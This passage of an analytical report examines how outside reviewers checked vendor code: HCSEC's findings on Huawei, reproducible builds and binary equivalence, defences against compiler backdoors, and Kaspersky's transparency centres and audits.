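In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-access equipment, which connects homes and offices to the network. The flaws were in the code that handled messages from users, and the old operating system made them worse because it lacked modern defences. Phone companies had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. As far as NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

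Huawei released its repair on time, but the repair included a new command that switched off the equipment's backup security checks. NCSC said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite all of the message-handling code, but Huawei rewrote only part of it. By the 2021 report, Huawei had fixed all the original flaws and HCSEC had re-examined the rewritten code.

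The episode is good evidence that the laboratory was useful. The laboratory found the flaws, NCSC had the authority to demand changes, and HCSEC noticed that the repair had created a new problem. The episode is also evidence against Huawei's engineering reforms, because the equipment had already been through them.

### Huawei's $2 billion plan

After the base station comparison, the Board asked Huawei for a plan to fix that one product. The plan Huawei sent in October 2018 was mostly a general security analysis, based largely on an American government guide, and it described how Huawei's engineering was meant to work instead of how it actually worked. NCSC and the phone companies rejected it. Four weeks later Huawei made another presentation, which NCSC thought was no better.

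Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software throughout the company. The Board welcomed the pledge but called it an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". It noted that Huawei had made similar promises since 2012 without visible improvement. The Board would want evidence from several versions of several products before it changed its mind.

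A year later, NCSC still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion, and it found "no sign of genuine transformation". Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones. NCSC suspected the company was fixing whatever HCSEC complained about in British products without changing its methods elsewhere.

This suspicion is hard to test with British evidence. The Board's 2021 report listed the plan among subjects discussed in earlier years but did not assess it. The plan's five years were due to end in 2023, after the Board had stopped publishing reports.

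### Carelessness or sabotage

In 2019 and 2020, the Board reported NCSC's view that the defects were not "a result of Chinese state interference". NCSC said they were a matter of basic engineering competence, and that many kinds of attacker could exploit them.

There is a good case that the flaws were accidental. They were spread across product lines, many were very common types, and the same coding habits appeared in places of little use to a spy. Huawei's programmers were also breaking the company's own rules. As part of GCHQ, NCSC may also have had secret intelligence, but the Board published only the conclusion, not the evidence for it.

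However, the statement covers only the defects that HCSEC had identified. It does not rule out other defects, or attempts by the Chinese government to plant one. Some readers missed this distinction early on. TechCentral.ie's *No evidence Huawei is spying on UK* reported the Board's first verdict as an all-clear from a body that monitored Huawei's technology for backdoors, although the Board had said only that the risks were under control.

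Suppose a product has 100 accidental flaws and one that a spy planted, which looks just like the others. If reviewers have an 80% chance of finding any given flaw, they will find about 80 of the accidental ones and probably the planted one too. But they would record the planted one as another careless mistake and ask Huawei to fix it, without learning that there was a spy. Their results would be almost the same if no flaw had been planted, so they can learn almost nothing from them about whether one was.

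Reviewers are more likely to recognise a crude backdoor as deliberate, such as the router's second password, because it is hard to explain as an accident. But they could still mistake it for an oversight, because HCSEC regularly found default passwords in Huawei's products that an engineer might have forgotten to remove.

The command that switched off security checks is an even better example. It would have looked very suspicious to a reviewer with no background, because it was a hidden way to disable a device's defences, added during a repair for a serious flaw. NCSC believed that it came from Huawei's poor repair practices. That is plausible given what else HCSEC had seen, but NCSC was inferring it from the company's habits.

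Bad code also helps spies. It hides planted flaws among accidental ones, and it may make planting them unnecessary, since an intelligence service could exploit the accidental ones instead.

Other records, such as who wrote a line of code, when, and what they were asked to do, can sometimes show whether a flaw was deliberate. NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace a finished product back to its code and the people who wrote it. But Huawei's records were so disorganised that NCSC had little confidence the company could find the root cause of a problem. The same carelessness that produced so many flaws would have made it harder to show that one of them was deliberate.

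Whether a flaw was deliberate matters less for the safety of the network, because fixing a flaw removes it either way. A review that finds and fixes many flaws probably removes some backdoors too, if there are any. But intent matters a great deal when a government decides whether to keep buying from the supplier. It might reasonably give a careless company time to improve, but not one that works for a hostile intelligence service. HCSEC found strong evidence that Huawei was careless, but could not rule out sabotage.

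### Huawei's reply

Huawei did not publicly dispute the main findings. In 2018 it thanked the Board for identifying "some areas for improvement in our engineering processes", according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. But it argued that other vendors should face the same scrutiny.

No comparable public record exists for Ericsson, Nokia or any other large supplier, so nobody outside those companies and their customers can say whether an unsafe share of 11% or 22% is unusual. NCSC hinted that the problem might extend beyond Huawei when it said it expected the new law to improve the security of every vendor's equipment and ensure that such basic faults were not endemic in anyone's products.

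NCSC found that Huawei fell short of both industry good practice and its own coding rules, which counts against the company even without a comparison to other manufacturers. Disabling a safety check under a reassuring name is wrong even if programmers at other companies do the same. But without similar reviews of other established manufacturers, the public could not tell whether HCSEC had brought Huawei's risk down to their level, as the government intended.

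## Checking that the reviewed code is the code in use

For more than eight years after it opened, HCSEC read Huawei's source code without being able to show that the equipment in British networks ran it. Its criticisms of Huawei did not depend much on that link, because staff also attacked working equipment and took binaries apart. Its favourable findings did, because analysts who found nothing wrong with a login check in the source code still did not know whether the routers in telephone exchanges ran that code.

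### How source and product come apart

A supplier may show its reviewers one version of the code and ship another, on purpose or by mistake. An intruder can also tamper with the build machine without the supplier knowing. *Reproducible Builds everywhere* (h01ger, 2017) describes a live demonstration in which a small addition to the operating system altered source code only in the computer's memory. The file on the disk was unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the tampering.

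Digital signatures don't close this gap. A signature shows that the supplier released a binary, but not which source code the binary was built from. A supplier, or a thief with the supplier's signing key, could sign an altered version and send it to a single customer, whose equipment would accept it as genuine.

### Rebuilding the product

Reviewers can close the gap by building the product themselves and comparing the result with what the customer received.

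1. The supplier hands over the complete source code of one release, with the exact tools and settings that its engineers used to build it.
2. The reviewers run the build on a clean machine that they control. They keep it off the internet, so that nothing enters the product except what the supplier declared.
3. They get a copy of the shipped binary, ideally from a phone company's own equipment and not from the supplier, and compute a fingerprint of each binary.
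4. If the fingerprints differ, they find every difference and explain it.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a whole file. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however long the file is. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter changes the entire fingerprint, so matching fingerprints are very strong evidence that two files are identical. Fingerprints that don't match show that the files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters.

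The fourth step is the hard one because two builds of the same source code usually differ, even when nobody has tampered with either. Suppose the supplier builds the router's software at 14:05:22 on 3 March 2026, and the software displays its build time to engineers who log in. The reviewers build the same source code on 10 March at 09:30:47. Their binary contains the text "2026-03-10 09:30:47" where the supplier's contains "2026-03-03 14:05:22". Only eight characters differ in a file of perhaps two million, but the two fingerprints look unrelated.

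Tool settings can cause much larger differences. Suppose the supplier's compiler, the program that does most of the translation from source code into machine instructions, is set to favour speed, and nobody told the reviewers. It copies the password length check into every place that uses it, while the reviewers' compiler stores the check once and makes the program jump to it. Both routers reject the hundred-character password, but the extra copies shift everything after them, so thousands of bytes differ.

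The reviewers can't ignore small differences between binaries. h01ger gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, that let a remote attacker take full control of a machine and came down to a single bit in the binary. GNU's *Reproducible Builds*, from the free-software project behind one of the most common compilers, notes that harmless differences can also be laborious to track down, and mentions timestamps, the name of the user who ran the build and the build directory as examples.

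### Removing the noise in advance

Differences between builds are much easier to prevent than to explain afterwards. *Definitions*, published by Reproducible Builds, a volunteer project that grew up around the free operating system Debian, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the environment usually causes the differences and that most of what it adds to the output is unnecessary.

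Dates and times are the largest cause of mismatches, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. The usual fix, described in Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, is a variable that build tools read instead of the clock. It normally holds the time of the last change to the source code, in seconds since the start of 1970. If the router's programmers made their last change at midnight on 1 March 2026, Greenwich time, the supplier and the reviewers both set the variable to 1,772,323,200, and both binaries carry the same date. The supplier also records the compiler's version and settings, including the setting that optimises for speed, and the reviewers copy them, after which the two fingerprints match.

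For tools that ignore the variable, engineers can strip the dates from the finished file or run the tool with a fake clock. The fake clock can cause problems when a build measures elapsed time, and it introduced new mismatches in the Tor Browser, a web browser designed for anonymity.

Much of the free-software world now works this way. Current versions of gcc and clang, the two main free C compilers, read the variable, and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of free-software projects, tells its Python developers to set it before packaging their work. Debian wants reproducible builds because its users receive binaries, and inspecting the source code doesn't protect them from a flaw that someone introduced during the build. Debian 13, released in August 2025, offers a tool that shows users which of their installed packages independent rebuilders have reproduced. That year,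 developers of Fedora, another Linux system, proposed making 99% of its packages reproducible.

Anyone can check these projects because their source code is public. Only HCSEC could rebuild Huawei's products, so everyone else had to trust its findings. But a laboratory could publish the fingerprint of every binary it had matched to the source code, since a fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the code. Any phone company could then compare its own equipment with the list without seeing the source code. This only works if the company runs exactly the version the laboratory checked, and Huawei's customers often did not.

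### From 2011 to the pledge of December 2020

The Oversight Board called a successful match binary equivalence. HCSEC had to show that the shipped binary was built from the reviewed source code and that it could explain any differences between the files, which did not have to be identical.

HCSEC first tried to rebuild a Huawei product from its source code in 2011, but failed because it did not have all the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. This also meant that analysts had been judging products without seeing all of their code.

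The problem lasted for years. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board called equivalence a key capability for long-term assurance and "a very challenging requirement", but thought HCSEC's early work was promising. That December, Huawei promised to supply full code and build environments, and to deliver equivalence for all its products.

Huawei kept the first part of the promise by sending HCSEC a new copy of the code for every product it had delivered before, and it finished three months ahead of the December 2017 deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The Board later wrote that full code for British products "appears to have been provided since 2017".

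The second part was much harder, because Huawei's own engineers could not build a product twice and reliably get the same binary. In its 2017 report, the Board described both the missing code and the unrepeatable builds but still found the risks sufficiently mitigated. A year later it lowered its verdict to "limited assurance". The evidence about equivalence had not become much worse, so the earlier verdict looks too generous.

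HCSEC had been doing most of the laborious manual matching, but by then NCSC had moved that work to Huawei's engineers and left HCSEC to verify the results. This saved HCSEC's scarce analysts time and gave the job to the people who could change the build. HCSEC still could not tell which skills the work would need, so it left three new posts unfilled in 2017.

Huawei began with four pilot products from different product groups. By the 2018 report, engineers could repeat the build of one of them, a broadband head end (which connects many customers' lines to the network), and the result matched the official release. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected phone companies to install that version in due course. It expected the other three pilots to follow in the first half of 2018 and all remaining products by mid-2020.

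Eight years after the first attempt, HCSEC had matched only one product, the head end, to its source code, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019. Nobody in Britain was using the matched version, because it depended on versions of other software that British phone companies did not have on their networks. Huawei had released binaries for other pilots, but HCSEC had not finished checking them. It was only starting on the 4G core network product at the end of 2018, and had put off the optical transmission product until 2019. HCSEC and NCSC doubted that there was any point in continuing, and agreed that it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch.

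The work continued anyway and went much better in 2019. By the end of that year HCSEC had verified equivalence for eight product builds, which gave the Board confidence that HCSEC had inspected those specific products as they ran in British networks. HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations that year, so it was still reading far more code than it could match to a product.

Huawei then pledged that, from December 2020, it would provide equivalence for the official releases of all the network products it sold to British phone companies. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board restated Huawei's pledge and said that the company had met the standard for eight product builds during 2020, "in line with expectations". It did not say whether these were the same eight as the year before. The Board has published no report since, so the public doesn't know whether Huawei kept its pledge.

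NCSC was not persuaded that the progress would last. It had wanted Huawei's ordinary build process to produce equivalence automatically with every release, but in 2020 it still described equivalence as "a bespoke project", which Huawei's engineers did specially for Britain. A supplier can assign extra people to eight builds for one important customer, then move them to other work when that customer's attention shifts, while its normal process goes on producing binaries that nobody can match to the source code.

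### Why Huawei's builds would not repeat

NCSC's main complaint was about Huawei's configuration management, which means keeping track of exactly which code, tools and settings went into each release. GCHQ had first demanded configuration management from Huawei in 2010. HCSEC described many of the failings in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings. HCSEC looked again in 2018 and found the same failings across the company's product lines.

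Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that engineers can create fresh for each job and then delete. Many of these machines still held source code and other leftovers from previous builds. A leftover file can end up in a new product without anyone choosing to include it, and a reviewer who starts with a clean machine won't have that file.

Many of the tools were long out of support. Some were non-deterministic, so the same input could give different output each time. Others optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings, as in the example of the pasted length check. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these environments.

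The source code was also poorly organised. Huawei managed product code, shared platform code and code from other companies in different ways. HCSEC found components that had the same version number but differed significantly, and components that went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one. Engineers therefore could not rely on version numbers to identify the code in a product.

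The unexplained differences between binaries were a security problem even if nobody at Huawei meant any harm. A one-bit backdoor would be easy to notice if it were the only difference, but almost impossible to notice among thousands of others. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that Huawei's products had "no end-to-end integrity", meaning that nobody could reliably trace them from the source code to the installed binary.

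### Five versions of one base station

Even a tidy build process has to be repeated for every version in use, and Huawei had many. NCSC expected Huawei to supply all British phone companies with one version of each product, preferably the same one it sold in other countries. In 2019, four British phone companies were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

Huawei said that all five came from a single global product line. The HCSEC Oversight Board replied that Huawei's patches for particular versions were extremely large, and that it had seen no evidence for Huawei's claim. HCSEC therefore had to analyse different code for each phone company, even though they had all bought the same product. It also could not rely on findings from reviewers in other countries.

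If a product has five versions and each is updated four times a year, the laboratory has to rebuild and compare the product 20 times a year instead of four. With about 40 staff and dozens of products, the laboratory could not have done this by hand.

Some of the variety arose because Huawei tested products with the settings a phone company planned to use and modified them to work well with those settings. The Board accepted that this made the equipment more reliable in normal use, but thought it could hide serious faults that would appear when the settings changed.

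Phone companies also added to the problem, because reviewers can't match a product to reviewed code if the customer is running an unreviewed version. One company had installed a Huawei text-message system despite the issues found in its evaluation, expecting to upgrade to the next version, which HCSEC would examine. By 2018 it still had not upgraded to any version that HCSEC could evaluate.

### When the compiler is the culprit

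Matching fingerprints do not rule out a backdoor added by the compiler. If the supplier's compiler secretly adds a backdoor to everything it compiles, reviewers who rebuild the product with that compiler will add the same backdoor, and the fingerprints will still match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how to hide a trap in a program from anyone who reads its source code. First, he changed the compiler so that it recognised a login program and made it accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could spot that change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone built a new compiler. Finally, he built this compiler once and deleted the changes from its source code. Neither program's source code then showed the trap, but every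 new compiler inherited it from the old one.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a defence called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let $A$ be the binary of the compiler under suspicion and $s$ its source code, and write $B(s)$ for the binary that compiler $B$ produces from $s$. The reviewers first confirm that the suspect compiler reproduces itself, so that $A(s) = A$. They then use the unrelated compiler, $T$, to build the suspect compiler's source code, and use the result to build the same source code again:

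$$X_1 = T(s), \qquad X_2 = X_1(s)$$

$X_1$ won't look like $A$, because $T$ translates code differently. But $X_1$ is a working version of the compiler that $s$ describes, so it should translate any program exactly as an honest copy of $A$ would. Compiling $s$ with $X_1$ should therefore produce an $X_2$ identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's trap and $T$ does not, the trap will be missing from $X_2$, and the comparison will expose it. Wheeler tried the method on gcc and on a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, and it detected the corruption.

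The method rests on several assumptions. $T$ must not contain a trap that affects this build in the same way. It can have other faults, even other backdoors, so an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. The reviewers' computer and operating system must also be free of the trap. The compiler must give the same output every time, which some of Huawei's tools did not. The reviewers need the compiler's full source code, which makers of commercial compilers often refuse to release, and $T$ must be able to compile it. Someone also has to read $s$, because a backdoor written openly in the compiler's source code would pass the test.

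Huawei's 2016 promise covered build environments as well as code, so HCSEC's rebuilds relied on tools supplied by Huawei. A rigged compiler among them could have gone undetected even if the equivalence check succeeded. This was probably not the most pressing worry with Huawei, because hundreds of ordinary flaws a year gave attackers easier ways in, and such an attack is hard to keep working across a jumble of old tools and versions. The risk matters more with a careful supplier whose code passes every other test and whose customers have more at stake than a phone network.

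### Flaws, updates and hardware

The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out in 2019 that linking the source code to the binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". If the source code lacks a length check, so does the product. A perfect match does make HCSEC's other work more useful, because phone companies can be sure that the flaws it lists are in their equipment and that a repair in the source code has reached the binary.

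A check that the reviewed code is the code in use holds only until the next update, because every patch creates a new binary. Huawei's patches often changed a large part of a product. Operators are most tempted to install urgent patches without a rebuild, since each day of checking leaves a known flaw open. Those patches can also be the riskiest. Huawei's fix for the critical flaws of 2019 added a command to switch off security checks.

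Comparing binaries does not check the hardware. Identical binaries can behave differently if one runs on a circuit board with a hidden extra component, and checking that a chip matches its design takes different methods from rebuilding a program. After the American sanctions of 2019, Huawei began replacing American parts in its products with parts from other makers, and HCSEC started examining the redesigned products late that year. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected that HCSEC would need more effort and skill in hardware analysis to reach the same confidence as before, and that this could limit how many Huawei products Britain was able to use.

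## Kaspersky's transparency centres and other visitor rooms

Few buyers have enough influence to make a supplier pay for a resident laboratory like HCSEC, and some suppliers offer at most a supervised visit. Kaspersky runs the best-documented programme of this kind. Its centres received 67 visits and completed seven product reviews in roughly their first seven years, but outsiders have learned almost nothing about what the reviewers saw.

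### What Kaspersky promised in 2017 and 2018

American suspicion of Kaspersky was as much about its customers' data as about its code. An employee of the US National Security Agency had reportedly taken secret hacking tools home and put them on his computers. Kaspersky's antivirus program detected the tools and sent details back to the company. Meyer noted that an antivirus program is more or less supposed to do that, and that the question was how Russia's spies had allegedly learned of the tools. Reading the source code could not have answered that question, because the program had apparently worked as designed and the answer depended on who could see the information once it reached the company.

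On 23 October 2017, Kaspersky announced a plan to open three transparency centres and have "an internationally recognized authority" review its source code in early 2018. The plan also included a review of the company's internal processes and new controls on data handling that an independent party would check. Kaspersky also raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $100,000.

In May 2018 Kaspersky went further. It planned to move its "assembly line", where it turns source code into finished products, to Zurich by the end of that year (Fortune, 2018). It also supported creating a non-profit organisation to review its source code and monitor its employees' access to customers' metadata.

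Kaspersky opened the centres and moved much of the data, but it never obtained the outside verdict on its code in the form it had promised. In its sustainability report for 2021–22, Kaspersky said it had looked for an organisation to review and certify the code, and had found that no such organisations or general standards appeared to exist. This explanation is not very convincing, because Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is much older than the promise, and Kaspersky now lists it among its own audits. However, a Common Criteria evaluation would still not amount to a verdict on all the code.

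Kaspersky postponed the assembly line and the independent reviewer to a second phase, "after 2018", according to its *We Put Your Privacy and Data Security First*. The company's current summary of the initiative lists neither among the main milestones.

### Fifteen openings and two closures

Kaspersky has opened centres in 15 places, and Kaspersky still listed 13 of them in November 2026.

| Year | Opened | Closed |
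|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zurich | |
| 2019 | Madrid | |
| 2020 | São Paulo, Kuala Lumpur | |
| 2021 | New Brunswick (Canada) | |
| 2022 | Tokyo, Singapore, Woburn (Massachusetts), Rome, Utrecht | New Brunswick |
| 2023 | Riyadh, Kigali | |
| 2024 | Istanbul, Seoul, Bogotá | Woburn |

The Woburn centre replaced the Canadian one and lasted about two years. It closed the same year the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software. North America has had no centre since, although the company originally listed the United States as one of three locations.

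Not all of the centres let visitors read code. Those in Rome and Utrecht, which are inside Kaspersky's own offices, give an overview of the company's practices instead. Kaspersky's announcement for Kigali also describes only an overview and a live demonstration of a code review.

### What happens on a visit

Kaspersky accepts written requests to visit from government bodies legally responsible for national cyber security, and from business partners and customers, including prospective ones. It says it is considering admitting academics, journalists and security researchers, who are the people most likely to publish what they find. It said the same in February 2023 and still does not admit them.

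Kaspersky can turn down any request that it thinks could cause a security breach. It also refuses all intelligence and law enforcement agencies with a mandate or the capability for offensive cyber operations. The rule makes sense, since such an agency could use flaws it found in the code to attack customers, but it keeps out many of the best-qualified reviewers. Read strictly, it would exclude GCHQ, which carries out offensive operations, and probably NCSC with it.

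Next, the visitor chooses one of three levels, which Kaspersky named after ski slopes. Blue is a general, largely non-technical overview of how the company develops software and handles data, in which Kaspersky's experts answer questions and demonstrate a code review. Red lets visitors look at some of the source code, and black is a full review of its critical parts. Only blue is available remotely, so anyone who wants to read the code themselves has to visit a centre.

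Visitors who choose to review code can ask for the source code of any product that runs on customers' own machines. Until July 2023 they could see the code of only the main consumer product, the main business product and the console that manages the business products. They can also ask for a list of the components in Kaspersky's products, documents on how it tests its software, and every past version of its software and detection rules.

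The detection rules matter as much as the code. A rule describes what a malicious file looks like, and the antivirus program downloads new rules all the time. If someone at the company added a rule that matched any document containing the words "for official use only", the program would treat those documents as suspicious and might send copies to the company, even though its source code had not changed. A visitor who had read the code would not know about a rule added later. Kaspersky deserves credit for opening the rules to visitors, but someone would have to search through a great many of them to find a bad one.

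Kaspersky's experts guide visitors as they read the code. Access is read-only, and the company says it will stop anyone who tries to modify the code or the rules and report any abuse to the local police. Its published visiting rules do not mention whether visitors may bring their own scanning tools, which HCSEC's analysts depended on.

Finally, visitors can compile a product from its source code and compare the result with the public version. Kaspersky has an advantage over Huawei here because it sells the same products to everyone, so a visitor can buy a copy anonymously and bring its fingerprint. But the visitor compiles the software with help from Kaspersky's experts, on equipment Kaspersky provides. A rigged machine could print the public version's fingerprint without compiling the source code.

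The visitor could expose this trick by changing one line of the source code and checking that the fingerprint changed too, but the ban on modifying code seems to rule that out. There is no evidence that Kaspersky has rigged a build, but a match in its own room is weaker evidence than a match on a machine the reviewers control.

### Who has come, and what they found

Kaspersky reported 22 visits from 2018 to 2021. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* gives 34 for 2022 and 2023, for a total of 56. In June 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported 67 visits and seven product reviews since the launch. If the company counted the same way throughout, it received about 11 visits after 2023, even though it opened three centres in 2024. It does not seem to have expected many more, since its 2024 target was at least five visits across a network of 11 centres.

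The number of reviews is less certain. In its account of 2022–2023, the company claimed "60 reviews" of its products over the first five years, which contradicts a total of seven a few years later. The earlier figure is close to the number of visits, so it probably includes visits of every kind, even those where nobody read any code.

Most visitors have been businesses. Kaspersky had expected mainly regulators, but said they were less interested than others. Its explanation was that regulators generally know how to inspect software for security, while businesses tend to lack the expertise to review code but want to understand how the products work. This does not really explain why regulators were less interested, since people who can read code benefit most from access to it. Some regulators may have had other ways to inspect the software. Others may have been worried about the Russian state's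 influence over the company, a concern that code review could not have resolved.

Visitors reviewed source code "only occasionally" and were most interested in how the company managed data, according to Kaspersky (2022). The company created the three levels because the first customers to visit Zurich had not really understood how to use the centre.

Kaspersky also began teaching customers and governments how to assess software, including how to review code and test programs with deliberately invalid data. It has trained officials from Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand, among others. These courses address a shortage of skills, but they also mean that some potential reviewers learned the job from the company they might review.

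Kaspersky's public figures do not include how many hours visitors spent, which products the seven reviews covered or what the reviewers concluded. The company cites no visitor's report. Given how much suspicion it faces, it would have good reason to publicise a favourable one, so visitors may not have written any for publication, or may have agreed to keep their conclusions private.

Outsiders can therefore draw only a weak conclusion from the centres. Kaspersky takes some risk by letting strangers read its code, and a company with a crude backdoor in its main product would be less likely to take that risk. The possibility of a review may also deter tampering, but only if reviews are frequent enough. Kaspersky had 43 products at the end of 2025, according to its *Scaling Security*. If it had released four versions of each a year for seven years, seven reviews of one version each would cover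 about 0.6% of the roughly 1,200 versions. Reviewers probably chose the most important products, so the real coverage is better than that, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

### What the other measures cover

Kaspersky presents the centres as one part of a larger programme, on which it says it has spent more than $9.4 million. None of the other parts involves outsiders reading the products' source code.

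In November 2018 Kaspersky began processing suspicious files that European users had agreed to share in two data centres in Zurich. It later did the same for users in the Americas, the Middle East and parts of Asia and the Pacific. The move affects which country's authorities can seize the servers, but it does not by itself stop staff in Moscow from opening the files over the network. The independent body proposed in 2018 would have watched for something close to such access.

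**SOC 2** is an American accounting standard for reports on a company's internal controls. A Type 1 audit assesses the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 audit tests whether they worked over a period. Kaspersky passed its first Type 1 audit in 2019 and moved to Type 2 in 2023. The latest audit covers August 2025 to July 2026. The auditors examine how Kaspersky develops and releases its detection rules, and whether its controls protect the rules from unauthorised changes.

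The audit covers only protection against unauthorised changes, so it is useful against a rogue employee or an intruder. But if the Russian state put pressure on Kaspersky's managers and they ordered a harmful rule, the change would be authorised, and it could reach customers even if every control worked. Kaspersky provides the full audit report only on request.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The certification company TÜV Austria first certified Kaspersky's data services under it in 2020. The certificate covers the systems that deliver and store suspicious files, and Kaspersky later had it extended to usage statistics. It does not show whether the antivirus program itself has flaws. The 2025 certificate applies to data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow, so some of the certified infrastructure is still in Russia.

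Kaspersky paid rewards for 59 reports of flaws in its products between March 2018 and the end of 2023, and for another 18 in 2024 and 2025. It described the first 59 as minor, but it had paid $23,000 for one flaw that could have let an attacker run any program on a user's computer with the highest privileges. The people who found these flaws did not need to visit a centre, and as far as the public record shows, they have done more to find faults in Kaspersky's products than the visitors who could read the source code.

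Kaspersky also publishes the number of requests it receives from governments and police. In the first half of 2026 it received 64, from Brazil, France, India, Russia and South Korea, and approved them all. It said that 63 concerned non-personal technical information, which implies that the other was of a different kind. Nobody outside the company can check these figures against a full list of requests.

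### The Austrian comparison of 14 vendors

The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) compared Kaspersky's business antivirus product with 13 competitors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The chamber, an Austrian business association, commissioned the study from MCI, a university in Innsbruck. AV-Comparatives, an Innsbruck company that tests antivirus products, analysed the network traffic and helped write the report, and a law firm in Milan checked the legal analysis.

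Peter Stelzhammer, one of AV-Comparatives' founders, was also the speaker of the chamber's group of IT security experts. AV-Comparatives regularly tests Kaspersky's products and gives them awards, though it also tests competitors' products. The study lists no vendor as a funder.

The researchers worked on the study from April to September 2025. For the legal part, they answered a fixed set of questions about each vendor from its contracts, policies and website. For the technical part, they installed each product on a test computer, browsed websites, opened clean and malicious files, left the machine idle for 24 hours and recorded what it sent.

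Kaspersky did well on the technical part. Its product was one of only four that the researchers did not see sending details of the computer's hardware, and the only one they did not see sending the network adapter's hardware address. Like all the others, it sent the Windows username and the names and locations of malicious files. The researchers could not decrypt some products' traffic, so an item missing from their tables may still have been sent. They also could not see what vendors did with the data afterwards, which was the main question in the affair of the stolen American tools.

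The study covers transparency centres only briefly. It records that Cisco, Kaspersky and Microsoft advertise them and that the other 11 vendors do not. The researchers took this from the vendors' own material, and their method did not include visiting a centre or reading source code.

Kaspersky's claims about the study go beyond what its authors reported. Kaspersky (2026) announced in January that it had emerged as one of the most transparent vendors, and its website says it achieved the highest score, meeting or exceeding industry benchmarks in 57 of 60 categories. The authors gave no scores and declined to rank the vendors, partly because certificates differ in scope and contract terms are open to interpretation.

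Kaspersky's *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”* acknowledges that the study has no ranking and shows how the company arrived at its figure. The company divided the results into 60 categories and judged that it exceeded the industry baseline in 18 of them (30%) and matched it in 39.

A survey in the same study may help explain why the centres are so quiet. The researchers asked 60 people, mostly from Austrian companies, to rate 12 considerations in choosing a security product. Protection against threats came first, with an average of 4.23 out of 5. Vendor transparency, which included visits to transparency centres, came second to last, though it still averaged 3.82.

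### Microsoft, Cisco and Huawei

Microsoft's Government Security Program, which dates from 2003, is open only to governments. National and federal agencies can read source code and technical documents for selected products at Microsoft's transparency centres, and they also receive information about current threats. An agency may well join for that information alone, so the number of members would not show how many read the code. Cisco's centres are closer to Kaspersky's, since business customers can also apply to review the source code and rebuild it.

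Huawei opened a transparency centre in Brussels in March 2019, about three weeks before the Oversight Board published its harshest report up to then. It presented the centre as a place to show its security practices, meet officials and let customers test its products. In 2021 it opened a larger one in Dongguan, in southern China. Neither had a government-chaired board to report on what the testers found, so customers had much more evidence for the problems reported from Banbury than for any favourable results from Brussels.

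| | HCSEC | Kaspersky | Microsoft | Huawei in Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | All year, with about 40 staff | Single visits of unpublished length | Visits by member agencies | Customer visits and tests |
| Who chooses the material | Phone companies, NCSC and HCSEC; NCSC approved the programme | The visitor, within Kaspersky's list and subject to refusal | Microsoft selects the products | Customers, from what Huawei makes available |
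| Tools and access | HCSEC's own tools, source code, binaries and working networks | Read-only code, guidance from staff and a supervised rebuild | Source code and technical documents in Microsoft's rooms | Huawei's own testing facilities |
| Published results | Yearly Oversight Board reports, 2015–2021 | Numbers of visits and reviews | No regular public findings | No regular public findings |

Visitor rooms have one advantage over HCSEC, which is that a government can do its own review. A Brazilian ministry can send its engineers to São Paulo, whereas countries other than the UK had to trust NCSC's account of what HCSEC found. This matters most to a government that trusts neither the supplier nor the supplier's critics.

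The ministry would, however, need to send enough people for long enough. In 2019, each HCSEC product evaluation took somewhat less than one person's working year. Two engineers spending a week in São Paulo would have about a twentieth of a working year between them. The supplier's staff would guide them, but they would have to spend part of that time learning their way around code that HCSEC's analysts had been studying for years.

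## What a reviewer can take away

A ban on copying protects a supplier's code much better than it protects the customers who run it. Two engineers who read a million lines in a week, about 40 million characters, will not memorise them, but they can easily remember one serious flaw. In the router's login check, for example, the flaw is that any input beyond 64 characters is written into neighbouring memory.

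### Designs and flaws

A dishonest reviewer could steal a design, or find a flaw and keep it secret in order to exploit it. The supplier bears most of the loss from a stolen design, because a competitor can then build a similar product without paying for the research. The thief usually needs a copy of the design, because much of a product's value is in thousands of small details that are hard to memorise. The exception is an idea short enough for a good engineer to rebuild from memory, such as a faster way of sorting network traffic.

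A leaked flaw mostly hurts customers, because attackers can use it against anyone running the same version, including people in countries that had no part in the review. It loses most of its value once customers have installed the supplier's fix, whereas a stolen design may stay useful for years.

The supplier usually decides whether to admit reviewers, but its customers have more to lose if a reviewer keeps a flaw secret. A company might reasonably accept some risk to its designs to win a large sale, and give little thought to how the review could affect its other customers.

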